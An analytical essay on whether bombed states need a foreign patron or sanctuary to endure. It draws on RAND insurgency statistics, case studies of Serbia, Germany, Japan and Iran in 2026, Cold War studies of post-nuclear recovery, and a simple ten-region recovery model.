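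The protected zones around Hanoi and Haiphong were partly untouched territory and partly a form of outside help. They were on North Vietnamese soil, but they were safe largely because of how China and the Soviet Union might respond to an attack on them. A bombed country that loses its patron may therefore also lose part of what looks like its own refuge.

### Evidence from insurgencies

Nobody appears to have tested the effect of sanctuary across a large set of bombed states. The closest statistics come from Connable and Libicki, who examined 89 insurgencies and recorded whether the rebels could retreat to a neighbouring country. They called the sanctuary voluntary if the neighbour's government was willing to have the rebels there, and involuntary if it was too weak to keep them out. Byman, Chalk and colleagues, in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, give Lebanon as an example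 of involuntary sanctuary, because for many years its government could not defeat the Palestinian groups attacking Israel.

The last column of the results table is the number of insurgent victories divided by the number of wars that had ended, including wars with a mixed outcome.

| Sanctuary in a neighbouring country | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Government won | Still going on | Insurgents' success rate |
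|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 48% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30% |
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 14% |

Insurgents with a willing host abroad won more than three times as often as those with no foreign sanctuary. Those with involuntary sanctuary won no more often than the average of 36 percent for all finished wars. But there were only ten such cases, too few for a firm conclusion, since one different result would have moved their success rate by ten points.

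Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary matters partly because it usually comes with other help. Of the 14 insurgencies with involuntary sanctuary, five had no outside support and three had only a little. Their regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, is consistent with this. State support for the insurgents had a clear effect. Sanctuary had less than half as much effect per step on its scale and narrowly missed the usual 95 percent threshold for statistical significance. Because the two so often occur together, a sample of this size can't separate their effects well.

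Sanctuary at home seems to matter as well. The RAND summary of the study calls it "perhaps as valuable" as voluntary sanctuary abroad. In Iraq's Anbar province, al-Qaeda in Iraq used the Syrian border and hideouts in the desert and countryside. American troops and local militias cleared the hideouts in 2007, and within a year the group had lost the province, although Syria had never fully closed the border. The militias had also turned many of the group's neighbours against it, which could explain much of the result.

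The second RAND study, *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2010), takes the government's point of view. It compared 30 insurgencies that began after 1977 and had since ended. The government won eight and lost 22. The study scored each case on ten signs that the government had cut the rebels' "tangible support", defined as people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. All eight winning governments showed at least three signs, and none of the 22 losing governments showed more than two.

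This perfect split is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers chose the cut-off of three for its fit to the data. One of the ten signs is that the insurgents could not maintain or increase their numbers, which is close to a description of defeat. Sanctuary is part of the definition, but none of the ten signs measures it directly.

Their comparison of support from abroad with popularity at home is more informative. In Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan, most people in the area of conflict backed the government, but the rebels drew most of their support from outside the country and the government failed to cut it off. All three governments lost. In Turkey and Croatia, the government lacked majority support in the area of conflict but cut off the rebels' supplies, and both governments won. Five cases can't settle the matter, but they count against the view that a united population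 is enough.

### How far this applies to bombed states

Insurgents and bombed governments need sanctuary for different reasons. Soldiers and police can arrest rebels at home, so rebels need somewhere safe to sleep, train and recover. A bombed government still holds its own territory, and aircraft can't arrest its troops. It needs protected industry more than rebels do, because running a modern army and power grid takes far more equipment than a guerrilla war. The insurgency figures may therefore overstate how much a bombed state needs a refuge for its forces and understate how much it needs factories abroad.

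The studies also count victories, whereas withstanding bombing only means refusing to give in. In Connable and Libicki's data, eight of the 29 insurgencies without sanctuary abroad were still going on at the time of the study, compared with four of the 46 with voluntary sanctuary. Some of the eight may have started later, but the figures suggest that fighters without sanctuary can sometimes hold out for a long time even if they seldom win.

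Patrons choose whom to help. If they prefer likely winners, the groups they back will win more often even if the help achieves nothing. *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* (2018) calls outside support one of the most significant predictors of rebel victory, but support could predict victory without causing it. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support. If that is because patrons pass over hopeless rebels, the benefit of having a patron would look larger than it is. It would look smaller if the strongest groups refuse help because of the conditions attached, since some of the likeliest winners would then have no patron.

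In *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, Rubin and Malone (2026) point out another gap in the data. Most datasets include only groups that were already fighting a substantial civil war. They omit groups that collapsed early because they lacked a sponsor, so the statistics could also understate the value of outside help.

Britain's and Ukraine's own resistance helped bring in the aid that later sustained them. Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act after Britain had survived the summer of 1940, when some American officials expected it to fall. Western governments sent Ukraine much heavier weapons after it had held Kyiv.

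Cases in which a sponsor withdrew are a better test, particularly if it withdrew for its own reasons. According to the RAND summary, state-sponsored insurgents won two wars for every one they lost, but those whose sponsor had withdrawn completely won only one for every four they lost. In the mid-1970s, Iran stopped supporting the Kurdish rebels in Iraq after settling a border dispute with the Iraqi government, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks.

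The Greek case is less clear. The communist rebels depended on Yugoslavia for refuge and supplies until July 1949, when the Yugoslav leader Tito closed the border because the rebels had sided with Stalin against him. They had lost the war by the end of the year. But by then the Greek army had grown to nearly 200,000 men against about 20,000 rebels, who had given up guerrilla tactics to hold ground in the mountains. Connable and Libicki call the Yugoslav sanctuary indispensable, though the rebels were already on the defensive when they lost it.

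## Bombed states with a weak patron or none

Rebels who lose their sponsor usually lose the war, but a bombed government has its own army, tax system and territory. Governments that endured heavy bombing with little or no foreign help are therefore a better test of whether a patron is necessary. The main examples are Serbia in 1999, Germany from 1943 to 1945, Japan in 1945 and Iran in 2026.

### What Russia supplied to Serbia

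Russia sent Serbia almost nothing that could replace what NATO destroyed, though Serbia appears on lists of aided societies because Russia took its side. On 7 April 1999, two weeks into the bombing, the lower house of the Russian parliament voted 279 to 30 to demand military aid and advisers for Yugoslavia, the federation that Serbia dominated. Such aid would have broken a United Nations arms embargo, and President Boris Yeltsin refused to get involved militarily. In *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a RAND study of why the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic settled, Hosmer (2001) finds that Russia's only military move was to send an intelligence ship to the waters just south of the Adriatic.

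Russia would have struggled to do more. Countries that supported NATO controlled the land and air routes to Serbia, and the only direct way in was through Montenegro's ports, which NATO could blockade. According to Kosovo Online's *25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia*, Russian commanders expected that sending S-300 air defence missiles would end in a direct war with NATO. They thought the Serbs could not learn to use the missiles quickly, so Russia would have to send crews, then troops to protect the crews, then a constant airlift of ammunition and fuel.

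Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenka, claims that he offered Milosevic S-300s and warplanes but that Milosevic refused, according to Euroradio's *Lukashenka offered S-300 systems to Milošević*. He says that by the time the bombing started, a blockade had made it too late to send the missiles. Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* mentions persistent rumours that Russian volunteers went to fight. Even if both stories are true, this help would not amount to a flow of supplies.

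Serbia's air defences were correspondingly weak. Yugoslav forces fired about 845 surface-to-air missiles and shot down two manned aircraft, whose pilots NATO recovered. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* records more than 38,000 sorties, including 10,484 strike sorties, and no allied deaths. North Vietnam had shot down hundreds of aircraft with imported missiles and guns. Soviet help explains only part of this difference, because NATO also had stealth aircraft and better jamming, and usually flew above the range of guns.

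Fuel was Serbia's most obvious shortage. NATO largely destroyed the country's only two oil refineries. The European Union banned oil sales to Yugoslavia on 26 April, and no fuel reached Montenegro's ports by ship after 1 May. Smugglers still brought in some fuel from neighbouring countries in return for payment, and they may have been Serbia's most useful foreign suppliers.

Unlike North Vietnam and Ukraine, Serbia also had no patron to help it rebuild. Hosmer cites estimates of $20 billion to $100 billion for repairing its infrastructure, at a time when the government had no foreign reserves and almost no prospect of loans. A wrecked power station was therefore likely to stay out of service. With winter coming, a long power failure would have threatened the heating in 75 percent of Serbian homes, as well as the water supply and the sewers.

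So Serbia had a patron only in the sense that Russia gave it diplomatic cover. Within eleven weeks it lost that too.

### Russia's move towards NATO's terms

Milosevic had expected more help from Russia. Viktor Chernomyrdin, Yeltsin's envoy, recalled that Milosevic "tried very hard" to draw Russia into the war, at one point proposing that Yugoslavia form a union with Russia and Belarus. Russia's first reactions may have encouraged him. PBS recounts that the Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, turned his plane back in protest on the way to Washington.

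Yeltsin had reasons to want the war over. Russia needed money from the International Monetary Fund to avoid defaulting on its loans from the fund, and it wanted private Western lenders to reschedule about $31 billion of bad debt. Yeltsin also disliked Milosevic, who had supported the attempted communist coup in Moscow in 1991. On 14 April he appointed Chernomyrdin to negotiate. On 25 April he telephoned President Clinton and promised to do what he could to end the war. Brookings (2016) traces the later diplomatic "squeeze" on Milosevic to that call.

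For more than a month Russia continued to resist NATO's two main demands, that all Serbian forces leave Kosovo and that NATO lead the force replacing them. On 27 May Milosevic was apparently still holding out for a force under United Nations command, and wanted to keep 15,000 soldiers and 10,000 police in the province. By then Russian officials believed that NATO was about to invade. Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, had deliberately left them thinking that an invasion was possible, knowing that they were talking to Belgrade.

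On the morning of 2 June, Russia accepted NATO's demand that all forces withdraw. Chernomyrdin flew to Belgrade that day with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, who read NATO's terms to Milosevic. Ahtisaari said that Russia had agreed to them, that they were not negotiable, and that any later offer would be worse. Milosevic asked each visitor whether accepting would stop the bombing. Both said yes, and he accepted on 3 June.

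Milosevic later said that if the Serbs had refused terms backed by Russia, their reputed defender, the world would have seen them as impossible to reason with, and "even more massive bombing" would have followed. As a politician explaining a defeat, he had reason to stress betrayal and overwhelming force, but other Serbian officials gave similar accounts at the time. They believed that NATO was ready to destroy the country's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories.

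Serbian leaders thought the limits on NATO's bombing were about to disappear, and Russia's agreement helped convince them. Hosmer shows that this belief was probably exaggerated. NATO's commanders complained that their governments withheld the best targets and kept tightening the rules for attacking the rest. Much of Russia's value to Serbia therefore lay in Belgrade's belief that Russia was holding NATO back.

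### Other explanations for the Serbian concession

Hosmer thinks the cumulative effect of the bombing mattered most, more than Russia's change of position, because it tired the public, alarmed Milosevic's associates and made worse attacks seem likely. Lambeth (2001), in *Operation Allied Force*, also calls the air offensive crucial. The US Air Force's Materiel Command (AFMC) quotes the military historian John Keegan's stronger claim that Milosevic's surrender proved air power alone can win a war.

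Byman and Waxman argue in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* that the bombing worked together with the threat of a ground assault, declining Russian support and the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Albanian rebel force in the province. They reject claims like Keegan's. Pape considers the invasion threat the most important factor. Hosmer doubts that it mattered that much, because NATO would have needed another two or three months to assemble the troops. He also sees little sign that the rebels affected the decision.

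The invasion threat and Russia's shift are hard to separate. Oleg Levitin, a former Russian foreign ministry official, wrote that only the expectation of a ground operation persuaded Moscow to help. If he is right, the threat reached Milosevic partly through Russia, his patron, which passed on the warning and then withdrew its support.

Without the Russian shift, the war would probably have lasted longer. It is less clear that the result would have been different, since Serbia would still have had no effective air defence, little fuel and no money for repairs. Its army was in much better condition. By its own declarations, Yugoslavia had lost a net nine of its 1,029 tanks over the year. The government gave in with most of its ground forces intact because it could neither stop nor repair the damage to everything else. That fits the view that outside help matters, but Milosevic was also giving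 up a province to keep power in the rest of the country, and a government that expects to lose everything has less reason to give in.

### German war production under bombing

Nazi Germany had allies, but none was stronger or richer than Germany itself. The Allied powers demanded its unconditional surrender and bombed it far more heavily than it had bombed Britain.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a commission of about a thousand American civilians and servicemen, studied the results at the end of the war. The table gives the German armaments ministry's index of munitions output, which the Survey used. The average for January and February 1942 is 100.

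| Period | Munitions output |
|---|---|
| 1942, average | 142 |
| 1943, average | 222 |
| 1944, average | 277 |
| July 1944 (peak) | 322 |
| January 1945 | 227 |
| February 1945 | 175 |
| March 1945 | 145 |

German munitions output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Some economic historians think the ministry measured the rise from a period of unusually low output, which would make it look steeper than it was. The Survey calculated that only 28 percent of the bombs dropped on Germany had fallen before July 1944, so the growth in output came before most of the bombing.

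Germany's oil supply collapsed much sooner than its munitions output. American bombers began attacking the plants that made synthetic fuel from coal in May 1944. According to the Survey, those plants produced 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. German factories went on building fighters that the air force had too little fuel to fly. Unlike North Vietnam, Germany had no patron to replace this fuel, and it lost Romania's oilfields to the Soviet army in August 1944.

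Germany took resources by force from outside its borders. In May 1944 about 7.1 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up a fifth of its labour force of 36 million, and many of them worked under brutal conditions. Economic historians estimate that France alone handed over about half of its national output in 1943. Neutral Sweden sold Germany roughly ten million tons of iron ore a year, from mines that the Allies did not bomb. Occupied Europe thus supplied some of what a patron would have, but it was not a sanctuary, because the Allies bombed factories and railways there as well.

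Germany lost France, Belgium and Romania in the late summer of 1944, just as the bombing was becoming heaviest, so nobody can neatly separate the effects of the lost territory from those of the bombing. Output in January 1945 was still slightly above the 1943 average, but factories were partly using up existing materials, and attacks on the railways were making it steadily harder to deliver coal and parts. Output fell by more than a third over the next two months, while Allied armies advanced into Germany from both sides.

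The German government never gave in to the bombing, and the war ended when Allied armies overran the country. Germany is the best evidence that a state can withstand very heavy bombing for about two years without a patron. It does not quite refute the claim that a patron is necessary, because Germany had conquered much of Europe before the heaviest bombing began and was living partly on what it took. A state with only its own territory and people would have had far fewer resources.

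### Japan's isolation in 1945

Japan, like Germany, had conquered its suppliers, but it needed ships to reach them. According to the Survey's report on the Pacific war, Japan began with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping, added 4.1 million and lost 8.9 million, more than half of it to submarines. American bombers began burning Japanese cities in March 1945, and oil imports had ended by April. By August the bombers had destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities.

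Japan's leaders still hoped that the Soviet Union, which was neutral, would mediate a peace better than unconditional surrender. Instead, the Soviets declared war on Japan on 8 August, two days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and one day before that of Nagasaki. The emperor announced the surrender on 15 August. The Japanese government, like the one in Belgrade in 1999, lost its last hope of better terms when the intermediary it was counting on sided with the enemy.

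Historians still disagree about how much each event contributed. The Survey thought Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, but critics have argued that its own interviews do not justify such confidence. Japan fits the claim that isolated states break sooner, but it also faced a blockade, an expected invasion and a new weapon, any of which could have ended the war even if Japan had had a patron.

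### Iran from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. The attackers hit about 500 targets a day in the first weeks. In 1999 NATO struck about 420 fixed targets in 78 days, but most of its nearly 10,000 aim points were within those targets. Even if the figure for Iran counts aim points, the daily rate was about four times NATO's average.

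A ceasefire brokered by Pakistan took hold on 8 April, the fortieth day. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, an opinion article, cites American estimates that the strikes had destroyed up to 90 percent of the industry that built Iran's drones, ballistic missiles and warships. It also cites a BBC investigation that in November found construction at two or more major missile sites and twelve other bases. The American government seems unsure how much is left, since on 6 November it offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities and the people who work in them.

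The ceasefire did not end the war. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports. In August, the American administration had reportedly opened back-channel discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026). Further talks in September achieved nothing lasting. On 23 November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks.

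Iran's government survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, new commanders replaced the dead ones, and security forces suppressed dissent. Al-Shalchi and Myre (2026), in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, found that the government had taken a harder line. The economy has done much worse. Prices in September were 89.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and the International Monetary Fund expects output to shrink by 7.6 percent in 2026. The rial fell from nearly 2.7 million to the dollar in early October to more than 3 million by the end of November. Sanctions and mismanagement were hurting Iran before the war, so the bombing can't explain all of the economic decline.

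According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. President Trump, who says he no longer needs a deal, said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The American navy had turned back or diverted 163 vessels in its blockade of Iranian ports.

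### Russian and Chinese help to Iran

Iran clearly had some foreign help, though nobody outside the governments concerned can say how much. Specialists discussed it at a panel in Washington on 23 April, two weeks after the ceasefire, RFE/RL reported. Nicole Grajewski, who studies Russian-Iranian relations, said that Russia had reportedly given Iran satellite images and assessments of the damage from Iranian strikes, which would help Iran aim the next ones. She also recognised Iran's drone swarm tactics as methods Russia had developed in Ukraine.

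Hasan Alhasan, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said that China had supplied rocket fuel ingredients and satellite data. He also said that a Chinese company had used AI to analyse images of an air base in Saudi Arabia a few days before a damaging Iranian attack on it. Russia's drone factory at Alabuga builds improved versions of Iranian designs. Another panellist, Matthew Tavares, thought the factory was probably bound by contract to send some of these drones to Iran if Iran came under attack.

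Much of this is conjecture. The speakers used words such as "reportedly", "indications" and "likely", and gave no figures comparable to the CIA's counts of trucks and tons for North Vietnam. Intelligence and components may also have done more to help Iran hit back than to help it endure, since they do not heat homes or replace lost income. But a missile factory can't work without fuel ingredients, so a small quantity of the right goods could matter a great deal to rebuilding.

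Alhasan concluded that foreign powers added to strengths Iran already had, namely its tolerance for punishment and its position on the strait. Iran also has a large territory, its own oil and missile bases deep underground, which give it some sanctuary at home. It seems to have had more material help than Serbia and much less than North Vietnam. Forty days is a short test, because the worst effects of isolation, such as running out of spare parts, may take years to appear. The American blockade is now making that isolation worse.

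### The Strait of Hormuz as a restraint on the attacker

North Vietnam's patrons limited the bombing there because the United States feared a wider war. Iran tried to limit the bombing it faced by making the war expensive. It attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed before the war. Oil prices rose worldwide, which raised fuel costs for American voters.

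Brent crude, the main international benchmark, cost $72.48 a barrel just before the war and briefly reached $126.41 on 30 April. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November congressional elections. The United States has not resumed bombing on the original scale. According to CBS News, the Israeli prime minister reportedly held back from new strikes in late autumn because he could not get American support. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, claims in Al Bayan's *طهران تُلاعب الأمريكيين بورقة «هرمز»* that his country has achieved deterrence in conventional war and now needs it in other fields.

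He may be claiming too much. The price peaked three weeks after the ceasefire, so the peak cannot have caused the ceasefire, although the earlier rise may have contributed. The attackers had other reasons to stop, including the heavy use of Patriot interceptors, which also left Ukraine short. They could also believe they had destroyed most of what they wanted to. Trump says he has not resumed large-scale strikes because the blockade works well enough without them.

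Closing the strait has been costly for Iran too. American commanders claimed in November that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of Iranian crude exports. Other Gulf producers found ways to keep selling. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports, relays an estimate that oil flows from the region had nearly returned to their pre-war level in October, before new attacks cut them by about a fifth in early November. In December, oil still cost over 30 percent more than before the war.

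Iran's experience is some evidence that a state without a patron can restrain an attacker if it controls something the attacker needs. Few bombed states have such leverage. Serbia tried to gain it by driving hundreds of thousands of refugees from Kosovo into neighbouring countries, but the cruelty only made NATO more determined.

### States with and without patrons compared

The table lists these four states first, then the three with strong patrons. For each state, the damage column gives one or two measures for which reasonable figures exist, so the rows cannot be compared on a single scale.

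| State | Time under bombing | Damage | Outside help | What ended resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 1999 | 78 days | Both refineries and about 50 bridges | Russian diplomacy, smuggled fuel | Accepted NATO's terms after Russia backed them |
| Japan, 1945 | About five months of heavy raids | 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities | None | Surrendered after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack |
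| Germany, 1943–45 | About two years of heavy raids | About a fifth of homes destroyed or badly damaged | No patron, but labour and goods from occupied Europe | Allied armies conquered it |
| Iran, 2026 | 40 days, then occasional strikes | Up to 90 percent of its arms industry, by American estimates | Some Russian and Chinese intelligence and components | Still refusing in December 2026 |
| Britain, 1940–41 | About eight months | About 41,000 dead in the year to July 1941 | Purchases, then lend-lease | Did not give in |
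| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | 44 months | About 80 percent of generating capacity by mid-1967 | Large Soviet and Chinese aid | Did not give in; signed an agreement after the raids of 1972 |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | More than four years | More than half of available generating capacity in one winter | Large Western aid | Still resisting in December 2026 |

The two longest periods belong to states with strong patrons, as we would expect if the objection were right. But Germany held out for over a year longer than the Blitz lasted, under far heavier bombing. The attackers also had very different aims and weapons. American planners limited the bombing of North Vietnam for years, whereas in 1945 American bombers burned one Japanese city after another.

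Endurance here means that a government survives, and its people may fare very differently. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, argues that Iran's leaders have preserved their institutions while depending more and more on coercion, so their survival is little evidence of public support. The Bombing Survey found that Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders but went on working, partly because the police state gave them little choice. A patron may likewise strengthen a government's control over its people. One of the Washington panellists described Iran's backers as willing to give some support "to keep the regime in power".

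Giving in can also be better for the population. Serbs celebrated in the streets when the bombing stopped, and no crowds protested against the terms. Milosevic stayed in office for another sixteen months, until he lost an election and mass protests forced him out. If he had held out through the winter, Serbia would be a better example of endurance, but many more Serbs would have gone cold or died.

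Seven cases can prove very little about the effect of patrons. Suppose that none of the three states with strong patrons gave in, and that three of the other four were defeated. If patrons made no difference, all three losers would still come from those four by chance about 11 percent of the time (4 of the 35 possible combinations). If North Vietnam's agreement of 1973 counts as giving in, a split at least this favourable to the objection would arise by chance 37 percent of the time. Both figures treat the seven states as a random sample, but writers remember these states because their stories are dramatic. A better test would record how much foreign help the target received in each of the 53 attempts at air coercion that Horowitz and Reiter collected.

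## Recovery when every region is damaged at once

Even the most isolated of these seven states had undamaged countries around it. Nobody was helping Japan in the summer of 1945, but once it surrendered, American ships could bring it food. If every country were badly damaged at once, none would have much to send. History has no clear example of this, so the evidence has to come from disasters that struck a single country, American studies of nuclear war, and models of a world without electricity.

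### Local and general disasters

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared modern catastrophes in RAND's *Disaster and Recovery*, a 1963 survey for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what might follow a nuclear war. A local disaster damages one community but leaves the society around it intact, while a general disaster damages the whole society. In a later summary for Econlib, an online economics library, Hirshleifer explained that the wider society provides a safety net in a local disaster, but a general disaster endangers that safety net.

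One of his examples of a local disaster was the bombing of Hamburg in July and August 1943. The raids destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 percent of those at risk. Electricity and gas were adequate again within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 percent of its former productivity. About half the survivors left, and around 500,000 of them moved permanently to other parts of Germany, so Hamburg did not have to house or feed them while it rebuilt. If every German city had burned in the same week, the survivors would have had far fewer places to go.

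Natural disasters show the same pattern. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed three decades of research for the American emergency management agency and found that local disasters generally had no lasting effect on regional economies. After the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, for example, enough outside aid arrived to keep food and housing prices from rising.

In *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, Hirshleifer (1955) tried to judge when a disaster becomes too big for this kind of help. He thought a national economy could support a few bombed cities, as several had in the Second World War. He seriously doubted that it could do so if hydrogen bombs hit the hundred largest American cities, which held 29 percent of the population. He thought undamaged areas were unlikely to refuse help because wars usually strengthen national loyalty,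 though loyalty between countries is much weaker.

Russia suffered a general disaster between 1917 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war while trying to run the economy without markets or money. The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) cites figures showing that by 1920 industrial output was 20.4 percent of its 1913 level and crop production was 54 percent of its pre-war average. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people. In March 1921 the government stopped seizing farmers' surplus food and legalised private trade. By 1923 industrial output had risen by 75 percent, but it was still only about 36 percent of its 1913 level.

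Hirshleifer thought the most fragile part of a modern economy was the exchange of food for manufactured goods between countryside and city. War makes food scarce, the government caps its price, and farmers deliver less because the money buys them so little. People in the cities travel out to barter for food or leave altogether. Factories then lose workers and have even less to offer the farmers. DBx's blog post *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints a passage from the 1963 survey in which Hirshleifer named threats to property and "disruption of the mechanism of monetary exchange" as causes of collapse that may involve no visible destruction.

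In western Germany the spiral stopped in June 1948, when a currency reform cut the money supply by 93 percent and officials began lifting price controls. Short-haul rail traffic immediately fell to less than 40 percent of its former volume because people no longer had to travel to forage.

If bad policy causes much of the collapse, a society might avoid collapse even without outside help. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, was fairly hopeful for this reason. He expected hardship after a nuclear war but found nothing in history to justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

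But both countries also had help from abroad, because each disaster affected the whole country without affecting the whole world. By the summer of 1922, the American Relief Administration was feeding about ten million people a day in Russia, during a famine that killed several million. The United States and Britain paid for food imports into their zones of Germany.

The Black Death of 1348–50, the subject of Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery: The Black Death in Western Europe* (1966), is closer to a disaster without outside help. It struck most of Europe within a few years and killed perhaps a third of the population or more, yet organised society survived. However, plague leaves fields, mills and tools intact, so the survivors had more land and equipment per person than before. Bombing usually leaves survivors with less property per person, as it did in Hamburg.

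### Kahn's argument that the countryside could rebuild the cities

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, thought a country could recover even from the loss of all its big cities. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, called thermonuclear war a catastrophe, but a limited one. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) divides the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of smaller towns and countryside. Kahn argued that the B country could survive without the A country and rebuild it in about ten years. He expected recovery to take longer after a worse war, and his best-known table gives one year after 2 million deaths, ten years after 20 million and a century after 160 million.

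The economic estimates came from a study Kahn had led, RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958). According to Hill, Kahn's colleague Paul Clark assumed that an attack completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, which had a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. Clark then used an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate what the remaining industries could produce.

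Clark estimated that output in the first year would be 56 percent of the pre-attack level, or about as much per person as in 1929 or 1940. Output after ten years would depend on how people used new machinery. It would reach 89 percent of the pre-attack level if they made consumer goods with it from the start, and 128 percent if they held consumption down for five years and built more machinery instead.

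Critics doubted that the surviving factories would make what the country needed. Clark himself found that a shortage of metals, building materials and machinery would slow recovery. In 1960 he and Donald Bear repeated the exercise with 80 destroyed cities and a more detailed model, and found that 13 of 23 manufacturing sectors could not meet demand. The country would need almost twice the instruments but only half the textiles that it could make. An enemy could worsen such imbalances on purpose. Hill reports that Goen and colleagues calculated, in studies of 1967 and 1969, that seven extra weapons would be enough to make petroleum a bottleneck.

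The models also used peacetime relationships between industries and treated the country as a single place, which hid transport problems. They assumed that money, property law and management would still work. Peterson and colleagues (1980) added psychological reactions to their model and found a level of damage beyond which these reactions would prevent recovery. *Social Effects of Nuclear War* rejects the comparison with Germany and the Soviet Union after 1945 because a nuclear war would disorganise the economy far more. The Cato Institute likewise argues that earlier work greatly understated the damage to society.

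A later objection is that the B country might be harmed too. From 1983, climate scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. If so, even towns far from any explosion would be short of food and much less able to help.

These are strong objections to the ten-year estimate, but they weaken Kahn's basic point less: a large undamaged area can help a destroyed one. That point doesn't apply if every region is damaged, because it depends on Kahn's B country, which is in effect a patron inside the same borders. Hill adds that most of the research covered only the American economy, although many other countries would probably escape direct damage, so even the standard studies of nuclear war were not about a world in which nobody could help.

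### Winter's race against shrinking stocks

In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, Winter (1963), another RAND economist, asked what a damaged economy would need to recover without outside aid. He considered a solution satisfactory only if it was permanent. An economy that fed its people for a year by wearing out its last machines would not meet that standard.

Hill sets out Winter's model. Let L be the number of workers and K the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and transport. Output per worker, f(K/L), rises with the amount of capital each worker has. The economy must feed its workers (c units each), replace worn-out capital (a fraction d of the stock) and meet fixed needs such as defence (R). The smallest capital stock that can do all of this, K*, is the solution to:

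L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

If more than K* survives, the economy has output left over to invest and can grow. If less survives, it can't meet its needs from current output, and without reserves it shrinks. Food stocks can temporarily prevent this, because workers who eat stored grain can spend their time rebuilding. Winter called this a race between rebuilding capital and running down inventories.

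*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that Atomic Archive has reproduced, predicts that production would fall before it rose, because factories would use up their remaining supplies and then have to close until they could get more.

### A model of ten regions

Winter's model has only one region, so it can't show the value of having neighbours. A hypothetical country with ten equal regions can, if each has its own factories, power stations and railways. A point is 1 percent of one region's full capacity. An intact region can do 5 points of repair a month, and a damaged region's repair rate falls in proportion to the capacity it has lost. A region at 40 percent of capacity can therefore do only 2 points a month, because it has fewer working cranes, trucks and workshops.

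The monthly change in a region's capacity, in points, is:

5 × surviving share + help from other regions − new damage

Suppose that one region falls to 40 percent of capacity and each of the other nine lends it half of its repair capacity, or 2.5 points a month. In the first month the damaged region repairs 2 points itself and receives 22.5 from the others, and it returns to full capacity in about 2.3 months. If all ten regions fall to 40 percent, none can lend. Each starts by repairing 2 points a month, speeds up as its capacity returns, and needs about 18 months to recover fully (ln(2.5) ÷ 0.05).

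The table shows results for different numbers of damaged regions. In the last column, the damaged regions also take 4 points of new damage every month, while the others take none.

| Regions that fall to 40 percent | Help for each, points a month | Recovery time without new damage | Recovery time with new damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 2.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.5 months | 11.6 months |
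| 5 | 2.5 | 10.2 months | 38.9 months |
| 6 | 1.7 | 12.0 months | Never recovers |
| 10 | 0 | 18.3 months | Never recovers |

These rates are invented, so the number of months means little in itself. Losing all outside help slows recovery, but can make it impossible only when there is new damage.

An unaided region needs 4 points of repair a month to keep up with new damage, and it can do that only if it has at least 80 percent of its capacity (5 × 0.8 = 4). A region at 90 percent does 4.5 points of repair and gains half a point, so it can repair slightly more the next month. It is back to full capacity in about 14 months. A region at 70 percent does 3.5 points of repair and loses half a point, so it can repair less the next month. It reaches zero in about three and a half years. A region that starts at 40 percent reaches zero in 14 months.

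Outside help lowers this threshold. With 2.5 points of help a month, a region needs to do only 1.5 points of repair itself, which it can manage at 30 percent of capacity. When six regions are damaged, each gets too little help and all six shrink. They would recover if the four intact regions lent all of their repair capacity instead of half. At that level of lending, up to seven damaged regions could recover.

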